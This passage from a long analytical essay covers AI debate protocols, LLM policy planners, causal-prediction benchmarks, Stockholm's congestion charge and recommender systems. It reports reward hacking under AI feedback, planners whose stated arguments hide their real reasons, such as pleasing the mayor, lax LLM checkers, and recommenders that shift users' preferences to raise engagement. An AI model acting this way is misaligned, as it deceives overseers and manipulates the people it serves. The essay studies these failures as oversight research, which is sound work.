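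Dividing the argument into fewer, larger links doesn't necessarily help. If the planner had presented four large links instead of twenty small ones, one check would find the false link a quarter of the time. But if checking a large link takes as much work as checking five small ones, the reviewer would have the same chance of finding it by spending that work on five small links.

Spare support in the argument does help. Suppose a planner claims that preschool pays off through five separate pathways of four links each, and that any three pathways would be enough. There are still 20 links, but the conclusion is false only if at least three pathways fail, which takes at least three false links. When the conclusion is false, one random check therefore finds an error at least 15% of the time instead of 5%.

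The planner must be right that any three pathways would be enough. In New Haven, for example, the parents paid nearly all of the extra tax, so a planner who counted the parents' and the children's extra tax as two equal pathways would make the argument look much sturdier than it is.

### The cost of dividing again and again

Each time the planner divides a false claim, the challenger has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part. If they do this d times, one debate catches a false conclusion with a probability of at least

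1 / ρᵈ

In the example of 60 papers in 90, ρ is 4. With three levels of division, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion, so about 190 debates would catch it 95% of the time. Checking everything would require judging 90³ = 729,000 small claims.

Dividing a claim into a causal chain does not reduce the reviewer's work. If a planner divides a claim into ten necessary links, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten again, there are 1,000 small claims. If one of them is false, a single random debate may have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it. Catching it 95% of the time would then take about 3,000 debates, so a reviewer would do better to check all 1,000 claims once.

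Li and colleagues also prove that a cleverer protocol can't do much better if the judge is its only source of information about the smallest claims. To be right at least 95% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false, a checker needs at least 0.9ρᵈ judgements. That is at least 58 in the example with the papers and 900 in the causal chain. With fewer, a checker that accepts a true conclusion 95% of the time will miss some set of errors more than 5% of the time.

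A reviewer can sometimes do better than these odds, because the limit describes the worst case and the reviewer may know where mistakes are likely. Someone who had worked in Bangladeshi villages would have used that experience to choose which links in the nutrition project to check. But a planner that knows what the reviewer will check can put its false link somewhere else.

### An agreed rule and a reliable judge

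Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees at the start on a rule for combining the sub-claims, and that the rule gives the right conclusion whenever the answers to the sub-claims are right. "Believe what most sound papers support" might be such a rule. For a policy, the rule is the composition claim, which is often what people dispute. If the rule had been agreed in advance, a debate about the heart-rhythm drugs would have examined only the two links, and not whether they were enough to support the conclusion.

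The rule can reject a division that people can't easily verify, in which case the planner loses. Applied strictly, it would reject almost every forty-year forecast. A meta-debate would let the challenger attack the rule, but the composition claim then becomes another link that the argument needs, and usually the most doubtful one.

They also assume that the judge is always right about the smallest claims. A person can find out how many children attend preschool this year, but can't yet check whether employers will still pay more for education in 2066. However finely a planner divides that second claim, some of the pieces will be about 2066. Other claims in a policy argument are value judgements, which can't be settled by checking records.

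Even a small rate of judging errors makes a dishonest planner much harder to detect. In the three-level example, a false conclusion loses 1 debate in 64. If the judge is wrong about 5% of the smallest claims, an honest planner now loses 5% of its debates and a dishonest one may lose only 6.4%. Telling them apart with 95% reliability then takes roughly 3,000 debates instead of 190, even if the errors are independent and everyone knows their rate. More debates don't help against a bias that makes the judge wrong about the same claim every time. When a commenter asked about such biases, Irving answered that they could give the wrong result even if people examined every branch of the argument.

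An argument based on many pieces of evidence can also fail because the pieces share an error. If three studies are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time when the studies are independent, but is no better than one study when all three used the same faulty data. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge can tell these two cases apart. Some economists who reviewed estimates of climate damage failed to do so.

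### Judges and persuasive style

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style could sway human judges, using four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, both working from the same facts. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, technical jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early point meant to influence how judges saw the rest of the debate. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

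The tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. Only 30% of the participants correctly identified which side was using a trick, and those who did were less likely to choose that side (48% against 63%).

Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one of six language models and moved none the other way, so an average attempt would probably have less effect. But training a system to win debates would also favor the tricks that work.

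Judges picked the right suspect 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the difference could partly reflect how hard each pair of stories was. But the first speaker won about 60% of the time in both pairs. The judges' accuracy averaged about 52% across the two pairs, little better than guessing.

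They also judged whole debates, whereas a single small claim at the end of a debate may leave less room for style. Among those who explained their verdicts, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This could mean that concrete claims are easier to judge, or only that the more careful participants looked at the evidence.

### Debates between language models

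Researchers have also begun to train language models through debate, mostly with another language model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team reports an experiment on mathematics problems using RLAIF, which means training a model on feedback from another AI. When the team trained a single model to please the judge, the judge's scores kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Ought had warned that training on a measure of results could cause this. With debate, accuracy rose along with the scores.

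Debate seems to need a fairly capable judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with advice from a single AI system on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped weaker models judge better, but only those above a certain level of ability.

The prover-estimator protocol has done less well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under it on long reasoning tasks. They report that the incentives did not work as intended, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

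Google DeepMind's team could check the answers to all these tasks, so they knew that accuracy was falling while the judge's scores rose. A city that trained a planner on forty-year policies would see the scores but could not check accuracy.

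## How well language models propose and check causal claims about policy

Researchers can check an AI planner's accuracy if they also build the economy it plans for. In *The AI Economist* (2021), Zheng and colleagues trained simulated workers to maximize their own well-being after tax and a planner to set taxes that made the whole simulated society better off. Each side's learning changed the problem the other faced, so the team let the workers adapt to random taxes before introducing the planner.

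In a very simple economy, the AI Economist's planner found the same taxes as an established formula. In a more complicated one, it outperformed the alternatives the team tried, even though the workers learned to game its taxes. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that ranking depends on how the researchers measured welfare and on workers responding only in ways the simulation allows. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), Trott and colleagues called their work with the AI Economist a proof of concept and did not endorse using its policies in the real world.

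The formula, by the economist Emmanuel Saez, gives the best tax rate on an extra dollar at a given income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value to society of an extra dollar for people above that income, compared with a dollar spread across everyone. The elasticity e measures how strongly taxable income responds to the tax, and a describes how quickly incomes thin out towards the top. If a is 1.5, e is 0.25 and G is 0, meaning extra money for the rich has no value to society, the best rate is 73%. Either doubling e or raising G to 0.5 lowers it to 57%. A government that sees only the 57% can't tell whether the planner assumes that rich people respond strongly to taxes, which economists can test, or gives more weight to their interests, which is a value judgement.

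### Language models as planners

In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, set income taxes for 100 simulated workers. The same model played the workers, using short biographies such as that of an entrepreneur who resents high taxes. The model's final tax schedule scored 93% higher on social welfare than the actual US schedule. Adjusting the model's schedule with a further search raised that gain to 114%.

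The welfare measure divides each worker's well-being by income, so helping the poorest counts for much more than helping others, and another measure could give a much smaller gain. The workers' skills never changed and they adjusted their hours within a single tax year, so the simulation leaves out slow effects, such as the years it takes extra graduates to reach the labour market after a tuition subsidy. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes another language-model planner, which made a simulated society more equal with little loss of output.

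A planner for long-term policy has to learn from results that arrive late. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) designed a way to train a language model in six simulated economies. They first scored some hand-picked policies. Cutting interest rates in a recession raised the economic loss from 216 to 248 over a short period, although such a cut could plausibly help later. A model trained on that score could learn to do nothing. The paper's tables comparing trained models still contain placeholders instead of results, so it does not yet show that the design works.

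*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3 8B on real evidence from 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and child protection. The models turned the reports' findings into recommendations, which the researchers compared with the 493 that people had written. Experts rated a sample of GPT-4o's recommendations at about 2.8 out of 3 for relevance to the evidence and 2.5 for agreement with the human version, and considered about 60% of them practical enough to act on.

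All three models are now old, and newer ones may write better advice. But the experts judged whether the advice was sensible, not whether it would protect anyone. They might well have rated the childbirth checklist highly, even though it had no detectable effect on deaths in India.

### Predicting what real policies did

To check a causal link, a model has to judge what a change would do. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested this on 40 policies whose effects researchers had already measured. For 26 of them, each model had to say whether the policy raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference, so guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-5.2 got 94% of these right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 70%, Claude Opus 4.6 62% and GPT-4.1 52%.

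The other 14 questions asked for a yes or no. The models got almost 99% right, but the correct answer was nearly always "no", so a model could score well without understanding the policy.

Eight of the 26 harder cases had counter-intuitive results. In one, a daycare centre introduced fines for parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. Across all prompts, the models did about as well on the counter-intuitive cases (69%) as on the obvious ones (68%). But these averages combine five very different ways of prompting the models. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

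| Prompt | Eight counter-intuitive cases | Other 18 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 70% | 73% |
| "Think step by step" | 84% | 97% |
| Detailed template for the reasoning | 85% | 98% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 65% | 48% |
| False claim that analysts agree there was no effect | 42% | 31% |

When the models reasoned carefully, they were wrong about 3% of the time on the ordinary cases and 16% on the counter-intuitive ones. A reviewer who trusted them because of their record on ordinary policies would therefore trust them too much on surprising ones. The false consensus lowered their accuracy even more, to roughly the level of guessing, so a planner that presents its own view as settled could easily mislead a model that checks its work.

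The test can't show how well the models would judge a new policy, because it used well-known studies that the models had probably seen in training. Researchers still dispute some of the findings, including the hardest one for the models, that laws allowing people to carry concealed guns increase violent crime. The test took place in May 2026 and did not include newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.2 already did far better than the other three models, so their failures are weak evidence about the best models now.

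### Designing a study and extracting claims

If nobody has measured a link's effect, the reviewer needs a study that would measure it. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 744 published policy studies for *InterveneBench* and asked models to design each one from a description of the policy and its setting. The main test used 74 studies published in 2025, to limit how much the models could rely on memory. The models had to choose a statistical method, define the groups to compare and state the assumptions behind the comparison.

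GPT-5.1 scored highest of the twelve models, at 0.578 out of 1. It chose the published study's method 49.3% of the time, and no model exceeded 54.1% without extra help. Of the 74 studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changes in places with and without the policy, so a model that always chose it would have matched the published study 57% of the time. The test may be too strict, since several methods can suit the same question and the best choice depends on the available data. The scores also predate the newest models, but they give a reviewer little reason to let a model choose the method alone.

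Extracting claims from a text looks easier. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro separately extract the main parts of each study's design. The two models' answers agreed 83% to 96% of the time, depending on the part, and agreed most often on the method.

Agreement doesn't guarantee completeness, though. The automated system that built the collection often missed results spread across long tables. Its summary of a study of support for rural grocery shops included none of the estimates, so human experts had to add them. These omissions matter because a reviewer needs effect sizes to check a planner's parameters.

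Evaluators also extract causal claims from interviews, for instance to learn why people think a programme worked. Causal Map (2025), which makes software for this, called the results of its own validation study encouraging, but its announcement gives no error rates. Its method identifies the causal links people claim and how much evidence there is for each, but doesn't try to estimate how strong the links are.

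### Assumptions the agent did not report

An AI planner will make many small choices while it works, such as dropping incomplete records from its data. That could remove most of the poor families from a preschool study without anyone deciding to exclude them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether language models can spot such choices in software projects. They tried eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on three sets of 100 tasks:

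- In one set, they deleted requirements from a project's instructions but left the code unchanged. The models had to find what the code did that the instructions no longer mentioned.
- In another, they changed what the code did in ways that its existing tests did not catch.
- The third used real work sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The models saw only the session before the objection.

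On the deleted requirements, Kimi K3 scored 0.494 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.456, where 1 means finding everything without false alarms. A tool that grouped related evidence raised these scores to 0.558 and 0.505. On the real sessions, no model scored above 0.52 out of 1 for identifying the decision the user would object to, even with the tool. Without the tool, three of the models found at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions but only 42% of the longest.

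These results are more recent than the others, but they come from software, where the code shows what the agent did. A search of a planner's records may miss its most important assumption. The preschool planner, for example, might assume that employers will still reward education in the 2060s and never write this down.

### Is the stated argument the planner's reason?

Suppose a model recommends preschool and gives the four-link argument about attendance, education, earnings and taxes. The recommendation may actually have come from something else, such as training texts that mostly praise preschool or a hint in the question that the mayor was in favour. The argument could then be a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

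Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tested whether a GPT-4o agent's answers depend on its stated reasoning by reversing the first step and letting the agent continue. The agent gave essentially the same answer for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but for only 20% of mathematics problems. Khanzadeh concluded that much of the stated reasoning did not determine the answers. That conclusion is too strong, because the agent could write new steps after the reversed one and often noticed and corrected the contradiction, as a careful person would. The paper also gives its sample size as 500 questions in one place and 30 in another.

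Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found a pattern of activity inside DeepSeek-14B associated with writing that a piece of code had a security flaw. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This suggests that what the model wrote had some connection with how it reached its answer, but the difference was only borderline significant.

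They also gave models questions with and without a hint that an authority favoured a certain answer. Another model could tell when the hint had changed an answer, but so could a simple rule that ignored the reasoning and looked only at the answer. A city can run the same test by asking for a recommendation twice, once with a remark that the mayor likes preschool. If the advice changes and the argument never mentions the mayor, the argument has left out part of the reason for the advice. The city should probably not rely on reading the reasoning, especially if the company that runs the model shows only a summary, which Li, Ma and colleagues warn can leave out doubts and corrections.

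An argument can be sound even if it is not the planner's real reason, just as a sound proof establishes its theorem no matter why someone wrote it. If a reviewer could check a policy argument as thoroughly as a proof, and confirm that it left nothing out, the planner's reason would not matter in deciding whether to accept the policy. An argument that states the planner's real reason can still be wrong. For example, a planner in New Haven would have been wrong if it had sincerely expected free places to raise enrolment.

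But reviewers can't check completeness that thoroughly, so they have to trust that the planner hasn't left out anything important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan that passes every check still has an undetected serious harm 5% of the time when the stated argument is the planner's real reason, and 40% of the time when it isn't. A reviewer who sees a 10% chance of a hidden reason should put the risk of serious harm at 8.5%. If the mayor test then reveals a hidden reason, the risk rises to 40%, even though every link is as well supported as before.

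The planner's motive for recommending a policy also matters if the planner will help run it. A planner whose real aim is to please the mayor might give good reasons for preschool today and keep defending it after the primary schools start losing teachers.

The reasons a model leaves out of its argument may still be good ones. Like the economist who has watched twenty school reforms, it may draw on more than it can put into four links. The reviewer can tell the planner that one link is false and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same, the planner should be able to offer another argument that the reviewer can check, such as the effect of longer hours on parents' earnings.

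### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A city could ask one language model to propose a policy and another to check it. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each is wrong about a share p of causal links and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong about the same link is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose the proposer and the checker are each wrong about 20% of causal links. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same link 4% of the time. This rises to 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if the correlation is perfect, in which case the checker catches none of the proposer's errors.

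Asking the same model again adds little accuracy because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In one test, taking the most common of ten answers to each question raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 72%. If the ten answers had been independent, each with a 69% chance of being right, the majority would have been right about 89% of the time.

Different models can share errors too. He reports that the hardest cases defeated all four models, but the published scores don't support this for GPT-5.2, which made only 22 mistakes in 400 attempts at the counter-intuitive cases. The other three models did share errors. On the daycare fines and the gun laws, they can't have been right more than about a quarter of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. Two of these three came from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so using a better model would have helped, but just switching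 to another company's model would not have helped much.

A language model may be an unreliable checker even when it is given the correct answer. Li, Ma and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the reference answers and asked them to judge other models' analyses of security flaws. Human experts had found 34 of the analyses incorrect. The three models, deciding by majority vote, called only 4 of those incorrect and the rest correct or partly correct. On DeepSeek-14B's analyses, their verdicts matched the human ones 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, all three models accepted an explanation that was technically impossible. With stricter instructions, they rejected nearly everything.

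A model might also favour its own work. Edwards and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Command R+ gave higher scores to their own recommendations. But averaging the published scores shows that all three judges, including Llama, favoured GPT-4o's recommendations when the writers had seen no example and Command R+'s when they had seen one. The judges mostly favoured the same recommendations and none agreed closely with the human experts, so a city that treated their agreement as three independent opinions would be overconfident.

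Checking by the same model can still help if the checker has new results to examine. Shi and colleagues built a system in which copies of one model designed a study, wrote code for it and ran the code on made-up data. Adding a critic that examined the results raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.550 to 0.652. The critic could detect when the code failed or gave a result that contradicted the design. It couldn't use the data to detect the model's false assumptions about the world, because the same model had generated the data.

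A reviewer can make the checker more independent by giving it records the planner didn't have, such as New Haven's enrolment figures. The reviewer can also ask the checker what free preschool places would do to enrolment before showing it the planner's answer, since even an invented consensus misled the models in He's test.

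## Stockholm's congestion charge and the change in public support

An invented consensus among analysts misled the language models in He's test. A planner can also appeal to a predicted consensus, admitting that most people oppose a policy but claiming that they will support it once they have lived with it. A reviewer can check this causal claim like any other. One of the best-known examples comes from Stockholm, where support for a congestion charge (a fee for driving into a crowded area at busy times) doubled in six years.

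### A broken promise, a trial and a vote

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. The national party then needed the Green Party's support to govern, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of a congestion charge. A heated debate followed, as Eliasson (2014) describes in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*.

The trial began in January 2006 and lasted seven months. Drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they crossed a ring around the inner city between 6:30 a.m. and 6:30 p.m. Traffic across the ring settled about 22% below its 2005 level, and congestion fell by 30% to 50%. A transport model had predicted a 16% fall in traffic, and a later comparison put the actual fall at 20%, so the results supported the claim about traffic.

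In September 2006, after the trial had ended, 53% of valid votes in a city referendum favoured keeping the charge. Some surrounding municipalities held their own referendums, and adding their votes to the city's gives a majority against. But only municipalities with centre-right majorities and opinion polls showing opposition to the charge held referendums, so the combined total doesn't represent the region either. The national government brought the charge back in 2007.

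### Six surveys of the same question

Between 2004 and 2011, six surveys asked people, "How would you vote in a referendum about congestion charges in Stockholm?" Most also asked whether the charge would reduce, or had reduced, congestion. The 2011 survey instead asked what would happen if the charge ended.

| Survey | Would vote yes | Would vote no | Yes, excluding "don't know" | Charge cuts congestion a lot | Charge has no benefit |
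|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 38% | 50% | 43% | 25% | 19% |
| 2005 | 30% | 59% | 34% | 19% | 22% |
| April 2006 | 48% | 43% | 53% | 31% | 17% |
| December 2007 | 52% | 28% | 65% | 31% | 14% |
| 2010 | 50% | 25% | 67% | 15% | 24% |
| 2011 | 57% | 27% | 68% | 22% | 24% |

Support fell from 43% to 34% during the debate before the trial, then rose to 53% by April 2006. The rise was therefore 19 points from the low, but only 10 points from the earlier level.

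The next increase, from 53% to 65%, overstates the number of new supporters. The share who would vote yes rose by about 4 points, while the share who would vote no fell by 15 points and the share who answered "don't know" more than doubled. The 2007 and 2010 surveys also covered only the city, where support was about 3 points higher than in the whole county.

Even so, many people changed their minds, and a general European trend is unlikely to be the reason. Hamilton and Eliasson surveyed Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon several years after the trial. Opinion in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, was much like opinion in Stockholm before 2006.

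### What people remembered

Asking people in 2007 whether they had changed their minds would have missed most of this shift in opinion. In 2006, 29% of people said they had become more positive about the charge that year. In 2007, only 13% said they had become more positive in 2006, which is too few to account for even the 19-point rise in people who would vote yes.

People were no better at remembering their own driving. Private car trips across the ring fell by about 30%, but the changes that car owners reported added up to a fall of only 5% to 10%. Three quarters of the owners said they hadn't changed how often they drove across the ring.

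### Did people learn that the charge worked?

Support may have risen because people doubted that the charge would work and then saw that it did. Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010) support this explanation in *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation*. They surveyed people in Stockholm before and after the trial. Afterwards, people believed the charge had reduced congestion, pollution and parking problems more, and cost them less, than they had expected. Schuitema and colleagues concluded that acceptance rose because people had experienced these benefits.

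The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because people who have come to like a charge may also judge its effects more favorably. Maria Börjesson, a transport economist who studied both Swedish charges, told KTH, Stockholm's technical university, that attitudes and beliefs about the effects reinforce each other.

The six surveys suggest that learning that the charge cut congestion explains less than half of the early rise in support. Between 2005 and 2006, the share of people who believed the charge cut congestion a lot rose by 12 points. In 2005, 63% of the people with that belief supported the charge. Even if everyone who newly adopted the belief had opposed the charge before, and 63% of them then came to support it, support would have risen by only about 8 points (12 × 0.63), not 19. Eliasson also found that support more than tripled among people who thought the charge had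 no effect on congestion.

Public beliefs about the charge's effects later became less accurate. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) found that, after allowing for other influences, the reduction in traffic grew slightly over five years. In 2011 about a quarter of people saw no benefit, a larger share than in 2006, but support stayed high.

This doesn't rule out learning. Someone might notice the emptier streets in 2006, decide that the charge is a good idea, and still think so years later after forgetting why. The surveys' question about congestion would also miss people who had feared crowded buses or a big bill and then experienced neither.

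### New habits and familiar charges

People may instead have found ways to live with the charge, such as taking a bus or combining errands. *The Gothenburg congestion charge scheme* (2016) reports on a survey sent to a panel of 3,500 car owners before Sweden's second-largest city introduced its charge in January 2013, and again a year later. Every group became more positive about the charge, and people who had changed how they commuted shifted the most. Adapting probably helped, although the people who changed may have been those with a good bus route. It can't be the whole explanation, because people who hadn't changed how they commuted became more positive too.

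Another possibility is status quo bias, a preference for whatever already exists. If people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, saving ten minutes may not seem worth €2 before the charge starts. A year later, losing those ten minutes again may seem worse than continuing to pay. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton surveyed people in Gothenburg before and after its charge began and concluded that status quo bias was the main reason for the change in attitudes (*Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, 2016). They attributed none of the change to benefits being larger than expected.

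Stockholm's charge stopped before the referendum, which allows a rough test of whether people simply preferred whatever was in force. If they did, support should have fallen. ACCESS Magazine reports 54% support in the last poll during the trial and 52% in the referendum, so support barely changed. But the referendum came soon after the trial, and after seven months of the charge people may still have thought of it as normal.

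### Did people's values change?

Only a change in values would mean that people had come to want different things from their city, for example by caring more about clean air and less about cheap driving. There is little sign of this in Stockholm. About 90% of people there wanted the government to spend much more on protecting the environment, but so did a similar share in Helsinki and Lyon. Because nearly everyone agreed, a shift would hardly show in the answers, and Eliasson reports no measure of general values from before and after the trial.

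He prefers the explanation that people came to apply different values to the charge. This is easy to mistake for a change in values, but people could have held the same ones throughout. Few had a settled view of congestion charges, so they judged this one by whatever it reminded them of. During the debate, that could be the environment, but also taxes, limits on freedom or a broken promise. After the referendum, the new centre-right leaders accepted the charge and set aside the revenue for a motorway bypass, so drivers no longer had to see it as an attack on cars.

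This might explain why opinion changed even among people the charge hardly affected. Among car owners who never paid it, support rose from 32% in 2005 to 69% in 2011. But this explanation is an interpretation of the history, and the surveys included no question about what the charge reminded people of.

### New York after January 2025

New York has charged most drivers $9 to enter lower Manhattan at peak times since 5 January 2025. A year later, the MTA (2026), the transit agency that runs the scheme, reported that traffic had fallen by 11%, or 27 million vehicles. *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap* (Kessler, 2026), written for a group that supports the charge, cites research that found speeds in the zone had risen by 11%.

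Kessler also writes that opinion flipped almost at once. Siena College's *Hochul* (2025), which reports a poll taken two months after the charge began, shows that it did in the city but not in the state. The table also uses figures from amNewYork (2024), Newsmax's *Poll* (2025) and a later Siena College (2025) poll.

| Siena poll | Question | State: for / against | City: for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
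| April 2024 | Support or oppose the toll | 25% / 63% | |
| December 2024 | Support or oppose its return at $9 | 29% / 51% | 32% / 56% |
| March 2025 | Should it remain or end? | 33% / 40% | 42% / 35% |
| June 2025 | Should it remain or end? | 37% / 44% | |

Between December and March, New Yorkers experienced the charge, but Siena also changed its question. In March, according to NY1 (2025), the pollsters told people that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to keep the charge and President Trump wanted to end it before asking for their opinion. Democrats wanted to keep it by 49% to 24%, and Republicans wanted to end it by 67% to 12%. Some of the city's Democrats may have been taking sides against Trump.

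The wording of a poll question can change measured support for a congestion charge more than months of experience with the charge do. Streetsblog NYC's *Tuesday's Headlines* (2025) reported on an early 2025 Morning Consult poll of 1,203 registered voters, in which 59% said Trump should let New York's charge continue, but only 27% of the state's voters supported it. That 32-point gap is larger than any change in the table.

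A recent Massachusetts poll asked 500 voters whether they would pay to drive into central Boston if there were less traffic, and 69% said no. It didn't ask whether they supported a charge. Streetsblog Massachusetts' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026) points out that someone who already takes the train could say no and still favour a charge. The headline's claim that fewer people would drive is too confident, though, because people in Stockholm predicted their own driving badly.

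New York also shows why a reviewer should check whether what people have learned is true. The MTA announced that pollution in the zone had fallen by 22%. But in August 2026, the city's Health Department published an evaluation that used a control site unaffected by the charge. It found that the charge had made no difference to air quality, according to The Jewish Press' *Study Finds Air Quality Improvement After a Year of Congestion Pricing* (2026). Anyone persuaded by the 22% figure came to support the charge for a benefit it probably didn't bring.

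### Places where support stalled

Across New York State, opponents led by 7 points in both March and June 2025. Gothenburg was still evenly divided after a year. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support in both Stockholm and Gothenburg rose at first, then fell slightly after governments revised the charges. A planner who cites Stockholm's 68% should not assume that people who accept one charge will accept a higher one.

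More than 70% of voters rejected charges in Edinburgh in 2005 and Manchester in 2008, where nobody had run a trial first, so neither city learned whether experiencing a charge would have raised support. Schuitema said in the University of Aberdeen's *Congestion charging more likely to be accepted if public experience trial period* that a trial without visible benefits would probably reduce acceptance, and advised choosing a place with serious traffic problems. This is sensible advice for a city that wants its trial to succeed, but if cities follow it, before-and-after surveys will come from the places where support was most likely to rise. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging*, a study of Bergen in Norway, similarly criticizes researchers for concentrating on successes and overlooking differences between parts of a city.

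### What later approval is evidence of

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people learn a policy's true effects, so support rises in 80% of cities where the policy works and 20% of cities where it doesn't. A reviewer who began with a 50% belief that it works should raise that to 80% after seeing support rise. If people instead get used to almost anything, and support rises in 70% of cities whether or not the policy works, the reviewer should stay at 50%.

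If people have adapted, their approval is good evidence that the policy burdens them less than they feared. It is weaker evidence that the policy achieves its purpose, and a survey of people who still commute into the city may miss those who gave up their jobs there.

Approval is even harder to interpret if a policy changes people's values. A city that built motorways instead might have led people to value driving and approve of the motorways. Each policy would then have helped create the values people used to judge it, so approval alone can't show which policy was better. The new values may be an improvement, but the planner needs a separate argument for that, including a reason to count the later preferences rather than the earlier ones. Eliasson worries that planners could otherwise treat the fact that preferences can change as permission to shape them.

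### Surveys that could separate the explanations

The explanations can all be true of different people in the same city, but they predict different patterns.

| Reason for the rise | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Learning | Support rises among people whose beliefs move closer to the measured effects. |
| Adaptation | Support rises most among people who changed how they travel and found it easier than they expected. |
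| Status quo bias | Support rises even among people whose beliefs, habits and values stay the same, and falls if the charge ends for long enough. |
| Value change | People answer differently when asked about clean air, cheap driving or fairness without any mention of the charge. |

To find these patterns, researchers need a panel that questions the same people each time. The six Stockholm surveys questioned different people, so they can't show whether the people who changed their beliefs also changed their votes. People also moved between the groups in the surveys. For example, a driver who stopped crossing the ring moved from "pays often" to "never pays". A panel in a similar city without a charge would show how much beliefs and values were changing anyway.

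Researchers can also state the effects in the question. Before and after the launch, they could ask, "If a charge cut traffic by 20% and cost you €30 a month, would you support it?" Because the question specifies the effects, learning their true size shouldn't change people's answers. If the answers do change, adaptation, familiarity or a change in values is the more likely reason, and the separate questions can help researchers tell which.

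In *The road to acceptance*, Schuitema, Jakobsson Bergstad and colleagues (2016) surveyed a panel in Gothenburg three times about attitudes and beliefs. A city that wants to test a planner's forecast of public support has to run the first survey before the policy starts. The 2007 survey in Stockholm showed that asking people afterwards what they used to think is a poor substitute.

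## Recommender systems and the preferences of their users

Stockholm's charge applied the same rules to every driver, and opinion about it changed over years. A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each person sees. It makes new choices for every user many times a day and records the responses immediately. Companies usually train these systems to increase engagement, meaning clicks, likes, reposts or time spent. If the training rewards later clicks as well as the next one, a system can raise its score both by showing users what they already like and by changing what they like.

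Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person with mixed interests clicks on 5 of every 100 items and a devoted follower of one political cause clicks on 8. Turning the first person into the second takes 30 days of political posts, during which the person clicks on only 3 in 100. At 100 items a day, the system loses 60 clicks that month and then gains 3 a day, recovering the loss in another 20 days. A system trained only to maximise the next click would never start this process, but training on a year of clicks would favour it, even if nobody at the company intended it.

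### Forecasting the shift before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argued that companies should forecast such changes before they release a recommender. They describe a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and an item as another list, xₜ. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's value to that user. Their method has three steps:

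1. A model learns from past records of what users saw and chose. It infers their preferences and predicts how these will change.
2. The model simulates how the same users would respond to a new recommender, one choice at a time.
3. The company compares the resulting preferences with "safe shifts", which it has less reason to worry about.

The first step needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, because no company can observe preferences directly. The third needs a definition of "safe". Carroll and colleagues used two definitions, one based on the preferences users started with and the other on those they would have developed if they had seen random items.

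They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table shows how the items that users chose under each of three recommenders score against three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used for scoring | Trained on the next click | Trained on long-run engagement | Long-run, with a penalty for unsafe shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the recommender produced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
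| Those users started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those random items would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

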